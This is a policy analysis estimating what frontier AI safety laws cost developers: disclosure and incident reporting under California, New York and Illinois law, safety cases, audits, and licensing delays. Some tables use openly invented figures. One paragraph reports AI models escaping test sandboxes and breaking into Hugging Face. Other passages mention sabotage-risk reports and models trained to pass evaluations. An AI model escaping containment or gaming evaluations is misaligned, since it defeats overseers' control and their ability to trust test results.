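Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, had already tried a similar method on three rules with official cost estimates. Rinehart told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at regulated companies. Two of the rules came from California's privacy law, one on risk assessments and the other on automated decisions, such as those about loans or jobs. The third, a proposed federal rule, would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter.

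| Rule | Official hours | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 400 to 580 | 90 to 250 |
| Risk assessment, later years | 18 to 36 | 150 to 240 | 40 to 150 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240 to 360 | 450 to 730 | 80 to 300 |
| Federal reporting, first year | 333 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) | 280 |

Rinehart concludes that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than officials did. This is fair for later years, although the official figures for those years weren't detailed estimates; California's economists assumed that costs would be 15% to 30% of the first year's. The first-year results are mixed. ChatGPT's range for the risk assessment includes the official figure, and its range for automated decisions starts far below the official one. For the federal rule, which most resembles frontier AI law, two of the three models' estimates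 were within about 16% of the government's.

The official estimate for the federal rule is uncertain. The Commerce Department estimated that reporting would take all companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, and it expected "between zero and 15" companies to report. Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours per company. If only five companies had to report, each would spend 1,000 hours, which is close to Claude's answer. Trade associations told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low, but they had an interest in a higher estimate.

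These figures are all estimates, so comparing them can't show which side is right. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review, which found that one agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours. He calls his own estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check, which seems the right way to use them. They suggest that disclosure takes a large developer hundreds or a few thousand hours a year, probably not tens of thousands. Time records from developers that have spent a year under S.B. 53 would be much better evidence.

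### Subtracting existing practice

Many developers did much of this work before any law required it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that had voluntarily published frontier safety policies, including some, such as Magic and Cohere, that are far smaller than Google or Meta. A well-funded start-up can evidently afford to write such a policy. More care is needed if a state can enforce it, and the law firm ZwillGen warns that companies may need to add detail to their existing policies and model cards and combine them into a single framework.

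The next table shows the subtraction for an established developer that releases four models a year and is subject to all three state laws. The hours are invented, but their total falls within Rinehart's range.

| Task | Full hours, first year | Already done | Incremental hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 800 | 75% | 200 |
| Four model reports | 600 | 90% | 60 |
| Incident detection and reports | 500 | 50% | 250 |
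| Internal-use summaries | 240 | 25% | 180 |
| Whistleblower channel | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Registration and records | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| Total | 2,440 | | 890 |

At $150 an hour, the established company's full cost is $366,000 and its incremental cost is $133,500. A developer that has just entered the upper tier, with one model a year and none of these practices in place, would need 1,990 hours, or $298,500. That is more than twice the established company's incremental cost, for a quarter as many models. A small developer in the lighter tier, which needs only a short model report and a basic incident process, might spend 240 hours, or $36,000.

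The "already done" column assumes that the developer would have continued all of this work without the law. John Bailey argues in a report for AEI that mandated transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. If the established developer would otherwise have dropped half of its existing work, the law's incremental cost rises from 890 hours to 1,665, or about $250,000. The law also achieves more in that case, so a high estimate is not necessarily an argument against it.

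New York's fee could easily exceed all of this, so an estimate that counts only hours may miss the law's largest cost. Large developers share the operating costs of the new oversight office, and its budget is the main unknown. For a rough comparison, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites an estimate of $7.5 million to $15 million a year for a children's standards board that an earlier California bill would have set up. If New York's office cost the same and six companies split the cost equally, each would pay $1.25 million to $2.5 million a year, or $3.75 million to $7.5 million if there were only two companies.

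### What developers have filed

Anthropic published its S.B. 53 framework on December 19, 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and was the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. In its announcement, Anthropic described much of the content as an evolution of what it had done for years, which supports deducting a large amount for existing practice when estimating the law's cost. But the company also kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, so its staff now have to maintain two policies and keep them consistent. The announcement gives no figures for hours or costs.

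A dispute over an OpenAI model shows why the drafting needs lawyers. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards that its own framework called for on models with high cybersecurity risk. The model had reached that level. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify the point in the model's safety report. Before 2026 this would have been only an embarrassment, but S.B. 53 allows civil penalties for large developers that break their frameworks or mislead the public about compliance, so unclear wording now carries legal risk.

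Incident reporting has probably cost very little so far because the duty is so narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The duty applies to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the incidents triggered the law.

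Outsiders can't yet count the incident reports that California has received, since developers file them with the state's emergency office, which will publish only anonymised summaries. Europe's experience suggests that some incidents go unreported when a duty is unclear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving the software repository RubyGems, and attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the EU's duty covers. If incidents also go unreported in California, the state's count will understate both the number of serious incidents and the cost of full compliance.

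The duty may soon widen. In August, OpenAI asked for S.B. 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation. In November, a California state agency recommended broader incident reporting, mandatory safety standards, and emergency shutdown powers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

Filing more reports would by itself cost little. Thirty incidents a year at 80 hours each come to 2,400 hours, or $360,000 for the whole industry, and developers would have to investigate most serious incidents anyway. OpenAI's proposal would also require developers to monitor models during training for conduct that could breach another company's security. Rinehart's estimate of hours does not include this engineering work, which may be continuous.

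### Three state laws or one federal law

A developer covered in all three states has to file some documents more than once, but most of the work behind them is the same. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical, apart from Illinois's audits. A framework or model report on a company's website can serve all three states.

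Suppose each state after the first adds 10 hours for each incident report, 5 for each quarterly summary, 40 for registration and 40 for a lawyer to check the framework against local wording. With one incident a year, each extra state adds 110 hours. Two extra states add 220 hours ($33,000), about a quarter of the established developer's incremental hours in the table above.

Reporting deadlines affect compliance costs more than the number of forms does. California's 15-day deadline is little help to a developer that must also report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, because it still needs people who can investigate an incident and approve a report over a weekend. Large companies already keep engineers on call for outages, so they may only need to add a lawyer and a safety researcher to the rota. A small developer in the lighter tier has to meet the same 72-hour deadline with fewer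 people to share the shifts.

Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a single federal statute should override state law because patchworks of rules have been costly and confusing for other digital technologies. Anthropic also wants a federal standard, for consistency. The leading proposal is the Great American AI Act, which two House members, one from each party, released in draft in June 2026. It would stop states from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

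There is arguably little patchwork for a federal law to remove. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the federal draft closely follows the three state laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. It also notes that the federal draft requires an independent assessment, which neither California nor New York does. Under the invented figures above, replacing three disclosure regimes with one would save a large developer at most $33,000 a year plus any state fees, and a federal assessment could cost more than that.

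In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but argues that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it overrides so much state law. The paperwork savings are too small to determine whether the draft is beneficial overall.

The cost argument for preemption is stronger for future rules than for current ones. New York's office can write new rules, California is considering mandatory standards, and other states may pass laws with different definitions. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. If each state decides such questions differently, a developer may need three frameworks where one is enough today, and the extra cost could grow from tens of thousands of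 dollars to hundreds of thousands.

Governments could remove much of the duplication without preemption. All three laws let developers meet certain state duties by complying with federal standards that are at least substantially equivalent, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). A federal incident-reporting rule could therefore replace the state reports, although New York would still want copies. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. If other states accepted New York's copy, developers would not have to file repeatedly.

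### Automated compliance

The hours spent on compliance may fall as AI systems take over the work. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) predicts that AI will bring the cost of compliance so close to zero that policymakers can stop treating it as an objection to regulation. Ohm argues that compliance is mostly simpler legal work: interpreting rules, summarising documents, assessing risks and writing reports. Language models are good at these tasks, and Ohm cites reports that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

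Ohm counts only the work of complying, not changes to products or behaviour. So even if the prediction is right, it covers the paperwork a transparency law requires but not the cost of better security or a delayed release. Ohm also accepts that running AI agents costs money and that some tasks will be hard to automate, such as board reviews, public consultations and applying highly ambiguous rules.

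In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier expect AI agents to take over much of the testing and monitoring of models, as well as tracking legal changes, training staff, filing transparency reports and corresponding with regulators. They exclude physical security, testing that depends on human participants, and mandatory waiting periods.

For the tasks in the table, this suggests large savings on model reports, registration and records. An agent could also watch for incidents and draft the first report within minutes, which would make a 72-hour deadline easier to meet. Savings on the framework would be smaller because, although an agent can write the text, executives have to decide what level of risk would stop a release, and the company is liable if the text is misleading. Automation would not reduce New York's fee.

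O'Keefe and Frazier also propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until AI can do most of the compliance work. Their example is a bill that fines anyone who exports a model's weights without authorisation, if the model cost more than $10 million in computing to train and makes it much easier for a novice to engineer a pathogen. The bill would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test could identify such models. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones. It would also have to cost no more than $10,000 per model and be available to every covered firm on fair terms.

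A trigger is attractive because it limits the cost for every firm, whereas a compute or revenue threshold only determines which firms pay. The paper concedes that the danger might arrive before the test does, in which case the law would come too late. The test's error rate would also be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, the government would have to try it on about 300 models already known to be dangerous, and the test would have to catch every one. There may never be 300 that differ enough from one another to make the trial meaningful. The companies best placed to build the test are also the ones the law would regulate, so some might be slow to build it.

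Triggers make more sense for expensive evaluations than for disclosure. Disclosure paperwork costs a large developer little relative to its revenue, and delaying the duty until a trigger is met would deprive the public of information in the meantime.

Whether automation helps small firms as much as large ones depends on its fixed cost. Suppose an AI system removes 70% of the hours, but running it and checking its work costs a developer $50,000 a year. At $150 an hour, the established developer with 890 hours saves $93,450, or $43,450 after subtracting the cost of the system. The newcomer to the upper tier gains more, because it has 1,990 hours and saves $208,950, or $158,950 net. The small developer with 240 hours saves only $25,200, less than the system costs, and is better off doing the work by hand. On these assumptions, the system saves money above about 476 hours.

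A shared service would change that result. Ohm expects cheap consultancies to use AI to serve many small companies at once. At $5,000 a year, such a service would leave the small developer about $20,000 better off. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest subsidies for smaller laboratories, and warn that a few dominant vendors could charge so much that the benefits stay with richer firms. Frontier developers can also run their best models at cost and use them before anyone else can, so a small laboratory may have to buy its compliance tools from a competitor.

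## Estimating the cost of safety cases and independent audits

The cost of a safety case is harder to estimate than that of a disclosure duty because the developer has to support a claim, and nobody knows in advance how much evidence that will take. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides the cost into documentation, which means keeping records and turning them into an explicit argument, and risk management, which means the testing and safeguards that the argument relies on. Risk management adds cost only for developers that don't already do it well. The paper gives no figures, so an assessor has to build an estimate from the individual steps.

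### The steps and their costs

The developer starts by defining the system and its use: how it trained the model, what safeguards it has and who will have access. This takes little time but affects the cost of every later step. A model that anyone can use for anything needs far more evidence than one that a few hospitals use for a single task.

The developer next makes a safety claim. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the claim is that the system has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Nobody could show this by observation alone, because 95% confidence would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer therefore breaks the claim into sub-claims that it can test. In the simplest version, called an inability argument, the sub-claims are that the model lacks each ability it would need to cause a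 catastrophe.

The evidence for an inability argument includes capability evaluations, reports from outside experts who try to misuse the model (red-teaming), and forecasts of how much users could improve the model after release. A separate team or an outside assessor then checks whether the sub-claims together establish the main claim, and reruns some of the tests. The developer revises the case when the model or its use changes. The example case covers a year of improvements to tools and prompts, plus further training that uses around 10% of the original compute. Beyond those limits, the developer needs a new case.

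The table marks each step as fixed or repeated and gives invented costs in millions of dollars. Revision has its own column because it repeats parts of the other steps.

| Step | Type of cost | Set-up | Each new model | Each revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define system and use | Repeated; staff time | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| State safety claim | Mostly fixed; staff time | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Break into sub-claims | Mostly fixed; staff time | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
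| Evaluations | Fixed to build, repeated to run; staff time and compute | 3.50 | 1.50 | 0.35 |
| Red-teaming | Repeated; outside fees | 0 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Review | Repeated; outside fees | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 4.20 | 3.00 | 0.60 |

The set-up cost is about $1.47 million a year when spread over three years at a 5% discount rate. A developer that releases one model a year and revises its safety case twice would spend $5.67 million a year, about 19 times the $298,500 that a newcomer to the upper tier would spend on the paperwork costed in the previous section.

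The cost of evidence is the most uncertain figure, because a developer can no longer rely on an inability argument once its model has the dangerous ability. The developer must then argue that its safeguards will hold, or that the model can be trusted not to misuse the ability. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting either argument and thought that research breakthroughs might be necessary. A developer in that position may have to fund a research programme to make a convincing case.

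This could favour smaller developers. A company a year behind the frontier may still be able to show that its model cannot cause serious harm, while the leaders have to make the more expensive argument. The advantage disappears when the smaller company catches up, although by then the leaders may have published methods it can copy.

### Can covered developers absorb the cost?

Buhl and colleagues accept that safety cases often cost developers more than specific rules do, and that rules give more legal certainty. They still prefer safety cases for deciding whether a deployment is too risky, partly because only a handful of well-resourced companies build frontier models, so the costs "seem bearable". They add that it is unclear whether the number of companies will stay so small.

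With the invented costs above, the argument works well for the largest companies. A developer with $20 billion in revenue, four new models a year and two revisions of each case would spend $18.3 million, or 0.09% of revenue. If it already did 80% of the work, its added cost would be $3.7 million, or 0.02%.

A company just over a $500 million revenue threshold, with $510 million in sales and one model a year, would spend 1.1% of its revenue on a safety case if it started from nothing. That is about 60 times the large company's incremental share, but probably still bearable for a company that spends far more on computing. The burden could be much heavier if a legislature based the duty on compute alone. The hypothetical start-up of 2029 that trains a 10^26 FLOP model for $19 million has $30 million in revenue. A safety case would take 19% of that revenue and cost almost a third as much as the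 training run. The argument that developers can bear the cost therefore depends on writing a financial threshold into the law, because a frontier developer may not be rich.

The argument also holds only if a company with enough money can buy a review. Suppose that 12 developers each release three models a year and revise each case twice, and that a review takes 1,000 hours for a new case and 200 for a revision. The reviews would take 50,400 hours a year, or about 25 full-time people. Even 25 could be hard to find, because each has to understand frontier models and risk assessment, be independent of the developer, and accept less than a frontier laboratory would pay. Releases also tend to bunch together when companies respond to one another, so the same 25 people might have too little work one month and far too much the next.

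### Safety cases in other industries

Britain has used safety cases longer and more widely than most countries, so its industries are the natural comparison. Cost figures are scarce and tend to combine safety cases with ordinary engineering. In November 2021, for example, the British government awarded Rolls-Royce SMR £210 million, alongside private investment, to develop a small nuclear reactor and take it through the regulators' design assessment. The grant covers design work the company would have needed anyway, so it is only a rough guide to the scale of nuclear projects.

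Elapsed time is easier to compare. The nuclear regulators assessed the EPR reactor from 2007 to 2012, the ABWR from 2013 to 2017 and the HPR1000 from 2017 to 2022, and the companies paid for the regulators' time. An assessment that long would outlast several generations of AI models. But a reactor's design barely changes once the regulators accept it, and a utility can build it many times, so even a very expensive safety case may be cheap per reactor.

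Since 2006, the operator of a British offshore oil installation has had to review its safety case thoroughly at least every five years and revise it when something material changes. If the installation lasts 25 years, the operator can spread the initial cost of the safety case over that period, while an AI developer that replaces its model every year has to recover the cost in one year. If the initial costs were equal, the developer's annual cost would be 25 times as high, before counting revisions.

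Rail is a better comparison for frontier AI because British regulations in force from 2000 required a safety case from each train or station operator, not one for each train. In 2006, safety certificates replaced these safety cases, and they too applied mainly to companies. A frontier developer could likewise write one safety case about its organisation and a short supplement for each model. Most of the cost would then be fixed, which would help developers with many models more than those with one.

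A cheap safety case can also be worthless. An RAF Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, after contractors and officials had spent four years preparing its safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards open, and that the independent adviser had supported the sign-off without reading the contractor's reports. Buhl and colleagues cite this review among their evidence that safety cases need a capable reviewer. A cost estimate that leaves out review to reach a lower figure therefore covers a different and much less useful document.

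### The EU's model report and developers' own risk reports

The closest existing equivalent for frontier AI is the Safety and Security Model Report, which signatories prepare under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act's upper-tier duties. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory has to describe the model, report its evaluations and safeguards, and justify its conclusion that the remaining systemic risk is acceptable. The signatory sends the report to the AI Office and, for its most capable models, generally updates it at least every six months.

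The Code treats 20 working days as enough time for most evaluations. Ten people working eight-hour days for that long would spend 1,600 hours, or $800,000 at the $500 hourly rate for senior researchers. That excludes computing and is about half the evaluation cost per model in the table above. A developer that already writes reports under the Code would have much of the material for an American safety case, so its added cost would be far lower than that of a company that doesn't sell in Europe.

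Developers have also voluntarily published arguments that resemble safety cases. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its own models would sabotage its work or its users' work, focusing on Claude Opus 4. The report, which was reviewed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. It came out five months after Opus 4 and covered only one type of risk. A full safety case would also cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers, and developers would usually have to finish it before release. It would cost several times more unless the sections on different risks shared most of their evidence.

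### What the audit laws require

No American state requires a safety case, but Illinois requires audits and Congress is considering them. The federal proposals began with the draft Great American AI Act, which already included independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess developers' safety practices (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*). The FRONTIER Act developed from that draft, and its sponsors introduced it on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

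The table compares Illinois's law with the two outside checks in the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | Illinois S.B. 315 audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
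| Main question | Has the developer substantially complied with the law? | Has it substantially complied with its own safety framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Who does it | Independent third party | Independent third party | Organisation with a federal licence |
| How often | Every year | Every year | Report at least every six months |
| Start | January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later | One year after enactment, or 90 days after qualifying if later | One year after officials license the first organisation with capacity, or 90 days after qualifying if later |

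The sponsors have since revised the bill. Representative Lori Trahan announced an updated summary, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service, November 19). Anyone costing the bill should check the thresholds and reporting intervals in the table against the new text.

The Illinois audit includes a review of internal controls and recommendations for improvement. According to the law firm Cooley, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor sees the unredacted versions of published documents, so the developer also has to arrange secure access. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking, which would protect secrets but increase the auditor's billable hours.

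Auditing a developer against its own framework gives the developer an incentive to keep the framework vague, because each specific promise is another thing the auditor has to verify, which adds to the cost of the audit. The FRONTIER Act limits this incentive by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks.

Federal verification takes much more work. The organisation has to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. This is close to the central claim of a safety case, but here the outside organisation makes more of the argument. The developer has 14 days to respond in writing to each assessment, the organisation has seven more days to judge the response, and the developer must send a further report to the government within 30 days of the assessment. Officials can order extra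 assessments after an incident or a major change to a model. A company in the top tier would also need the yearly audit, because the bill's duties are cumulative.

Developers seem unlikely to have to pay for both an Illinois audit and a federal one. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements. Even without that clause, Illinois can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard if that standard also requires independent audits.

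### Estimating the price of an audit

No company has yet undergone an Illinois audit, so any cost estimate has to be based on staffing costs. Fortune reported in January 2026 that AVERI, an institute founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, was seeking $13 million to support 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. AVERI works on auditing standards and does not audit companies, but it hires people with skills similar to those of auditors.

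The size of the audit team depends on how much certainty the law requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. Suppose an Illinois audit is near the bottom of that range and needs a team of between six people for three months and ten people for six months. The table adds one hour of the developer's own staff time for every two hours the auditor works, at $150 an hour.

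| | Small audit | Large audit |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's time | 1.5 person-years | 5 person-years |
| Auditor's cost | $0.70 million | $2.32 million |
| Developer's staff time | $0.23 million | $0.75 million |
| Total | $0.92 million | $3.07 million |

For the company with $510 million in revenue, this is 0.2% to 0.6% of revenue. A commercial auditor would add a profit margin and the cost of insurance. Legal costs are also likely to rise, since Cooley warns that audit findings could become evidence in lawsuits and guide regulators' investigations. Cooley advises companies on such audits, so it has something to gain from the warning, but a plaintiff would plainly be interested in a published list of a company's safety failures.

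A company that barely meets the financial tests for the FRONTIER Act's audit could have revenue of about $17 million a year and AI spending of $333 million. The audit would cost 5.5% to 18% of its revenue but less than 1% of its AI spending. Spending is the better measure here because the audit would add little to the loss its investors already fund.

Federal verification by ten people working all year would cost $4.6 million at AVERI's rate. That is about 0.3% of annual revenue for a company at the bottom of the top tier, which averages about $1.7 billion a year. The bill gives licensed organisations immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except in cases of wilful misconduct. This should lower their insurance costs and therefore their fees, although it also gives them less reason to be careful.

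### How a shortage of auditors favours large clients

These estimates assume that auditors are available to hire. Akerman, another law firm, points out that AI safety auditing has no widely recognised certification standards, and doubts that there will be enough capacity by 2028. The methods are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's federal blueprint for relying on audits and severe-risk evaluations whose methodologies "do not yet exist".

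The shortage is probably less severe for Illinois's audits than for federal verification. An accounting firm can check whether a company followed its procedures, while judging whether safeguards are adequate takes much rarer knowledge. The Illinois bill's House sponsor expects large accounting firms to enter the market, though they would need to hire technical staff because the law requires expertise in frontier AI safety.

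The small number of covered developers also limits the supply of auditors. Akerman estimates that Illinois's law reaches perhaps a dozen companies. At the auditors' costs above, all their audits together would bring in $8 million to $28 million a year, which can't support many specialist firms. Buhl and colleagues say that having few developers makes thorough review easier, but this is true only if enough reviewers stay in such a small market.

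Suppose 12 developers need audits but auditors have time for only ten. Fees rise until two developers drop out. A company with $20 billion in revenue can easily pay $10 million, which is 0.05% of its revenue, but the same fee is 2% of revenue for the company with $510 million. Auditors may prefer the larger client even at the same price, because it offers several years of work and already keeps good records. A newcomer also has only 90 days after qualifying to find an auditor, and established companies may have already booked the good auditors.

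Penalties affect how high audit fees can go. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts Illinois's maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A small developer facing a $10 million fee might rationally skip the audit and pay the penalty, if it could tolerate the publicity. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $1 million a day removes that option. If every auditor were busy, a developer that had done nothing unsafe could owe $30 million after a month.

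Large companies could face one disadvantage under the FRONTIER Act, which bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. If officials interpret this broadly, an organisation that sells red-teaming to a company could not also audit it. The biggest developers buy the most outside testing, so they would have fewer auditors to choose from.

An auditor with few clients also depends heavily on each one. If it has three, losing one cuts its income by about a third. The FRONTIER Act forbids a developer from tying payment to the audit's results, but a developer that dislikes the results can still hire another auditor the following year. The largest clients therefore have the most influence over an auditor.

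### Shared evaluators and assigned auditors

Building the evaluations is the largest fixed cost in a safety case, at $3.5 million in the invented figures, and each developer would pay less if several shared one set. If six developers split the cost equally, each would pay about $580,000. If they paid in proportion to revenue, and five of them had revenue of $20 billion each, the company with $510 million would pay about $18,000. A government institute could build the evaluations, or the developers could fund a non-profit to do so.

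If a shared evaluation misses a danger, it misses it for every developer, and companies may learn to train their models to pass. An evaluator that works inside several competing laboratories also needs strict rules about what information its staff can take from one to another. A sensible compromise would be for developers to share the standard tests and each pay for tests of whatever is unusual about its own model.

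Government assignment addresses both the bidding and the pressure on auditors to be lenient. The best evidence comes from Gujarat in India, where industrial plants had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which some plants instead received a randomly assigned auditor, paid at a fixed rate from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and their plants cut emissions. The conflict of interest is the same in AI audits, but the size of the effect may not transfer, because measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI safety framework.

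The FRONTIER Act adopts only part of this approach. It lets officials order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, much like the repeated measurements in Gujarat. However, each developer chooses its verification organisation. Assigning organisations at a fixed fee would stop large developers from outbidding small ones. But it would not create more auditors, and with only three or four organisations, a random draw would often give a developer the one it would have chosen anyway.

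Legislators can also adjust the timing. Illinois's audit duty begins for every established developer on the same day in January 2028, and staggering the start over a year would let the same auditors serve more companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, verification isn't required until officials have licensed at least one organisation with capacity. That protects developers from a duty they can't meet, but a single organisation with room for one client would start the one-year period for all of them. A better trigger would be enough licensed capacity for every covered developer, and the bill already requires the Government Accountability Office to report on that capacity each year.

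The EU's Code lets a signatory go without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. This would protect a small developer that evaluators would serve last, but a company that wanted to avoid evaluation could write a call that nobody would answer. An American version would need an official to confirm that the search was genuine.

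## Estimating the cost of licensing and pre-release approval

A developer that needs permission has to prepare much the same evidence as for a safety case, then pay a fee, wait for a decision and risk refusal. It also has to plan around the discretion of the officials who decide. For a frontier developer, the fee is probably the smallest of these costs and the delay the largest, although the delay is not billed.

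### What needs permission

A legislature can license the developer, approve each large training run, or approve each release. The wait does different damage in each case.

| | When the developer applies | What the wait holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Developer licence | Once, then at each renewal | All frontier work at a new company; usually nothing at a company that is renewing |
| Training approval | Before each large run | Reserved chips and the researchers who planned the run |
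| Release approval | After training each model, and perhaps after major updates | A finished model that rivals may soon match |

A developer licence is mostly a fixed cost, so it burdens newcomers most. Waiting for training approval can also be hard on them. Suppose a start-up has rented 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each. Leaving them idle during the wait costs $480,000 a day, or $21.6 million over 45 days. A large company could use the same chips to serve its customers in the meantime. The start-up could avoid the cost by applying before the rental began, if it already knew what it wanted to train.

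*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed proposal for approving both training and release, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. Before training a model above a large compute threshold, a developer would need an authorisation covering the timetable, the expected growth in capabilities, and safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would list its requirements and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" setting out how the developer could legally release it.

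### A 45-day wait

In a hypothetical example, a large firm earns $4 billion a month, and its new model would raise that by 5%, or $200 million. If the firm waits 45 days for approval, it forgoes about $300 million, or 0.6% of its annual revenue. A start-up whose only product is awaiting approval has $60 million in the bank and spends $10 million a month. During the same wait it uses up $15 million, a quarter of its cash.

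| Added wait | Large firm: forgone revenue | Share of annual revenue | Start-up: cash used | Share of cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | $100 million | 0.2% | $5 million | 8% |
| 45 days | $300 million | 0.6% | $15 million | 25% |
| 135 days | $900 million | 1.9% | $45 million | 75% |

The large firm probably loses less than $300 million, because serving customers costs money. If half of the extra revenue would have gone on computing, the firm loses $150 million. Some of the new sales would have come from rivals, who keep those customers for another six weeks, so that part is a loss to the firm but not to the economy. However, if rivals will match the model within six months, the wait takes up about a quarter of the firm's time in the lead, and some customers who sign with a competitor in the meantime may never come back.

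The start-up's $15 million needs a different correction, because the company would have paid its staff during those 45 days anyway and they can work on the next model. Little of the money is wasted, but the company loses time to raise more. Its cash would last six months from the day the model was ready, and only four and a half months' worth would be left after the wait. If investors want to see customers before they commit and a funding round then takes four months, the company has about two weeks to spare.

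The large firm's figure is forgone revenue and the start-up's is spending, so an assessor should not add them. The large firm loses 20 times as much money, so its loss is the main item in an estimate of total cost. But the wait can't bankrupt it, because its existing products keep selling. An assessor asking whether a regime keeps newcomers out should use the start-up's figure.

### Access during testing

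The added wait depends heavily on when the regulator can start. Developers test their models before release anyway, and a review that runs alongside those tests may add little or nothing:

added wait = access day + review length − planned release day (or zero, if that is negative)

If a developer plans 60 days of testing before release and the regulator gets access on day 15, a 45-day review ends on the planned release date and does not delay it. If the regulator gets access on day 30, the release is delayed by 15 days, as in the first row of the table.

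Early access helps less when a company tests quickly. A start-up that planned two weeks of testing would still wait 31 days and spend $10.3 million, or 17% of its cash, even if the regulator had access from the first day. The large firm with 60 days of testing would lose nothing under the same rule.

Developers also keep adjusting a model while they test it, so reviewers may examine a version that nobody releases. Legislators therefore have to specify which changes restart the review. Early access is of very little use if every change does, but a developer could submit a safer version than the one it releases if no change does.

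### Refusal and discretion

Drug approval gives some idea of how often a first application fails. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs* (Sacks et al., 2014) examined 302 applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved half of them at the first attempt and another 71 after resubmission, which added a median delay of 435 days.

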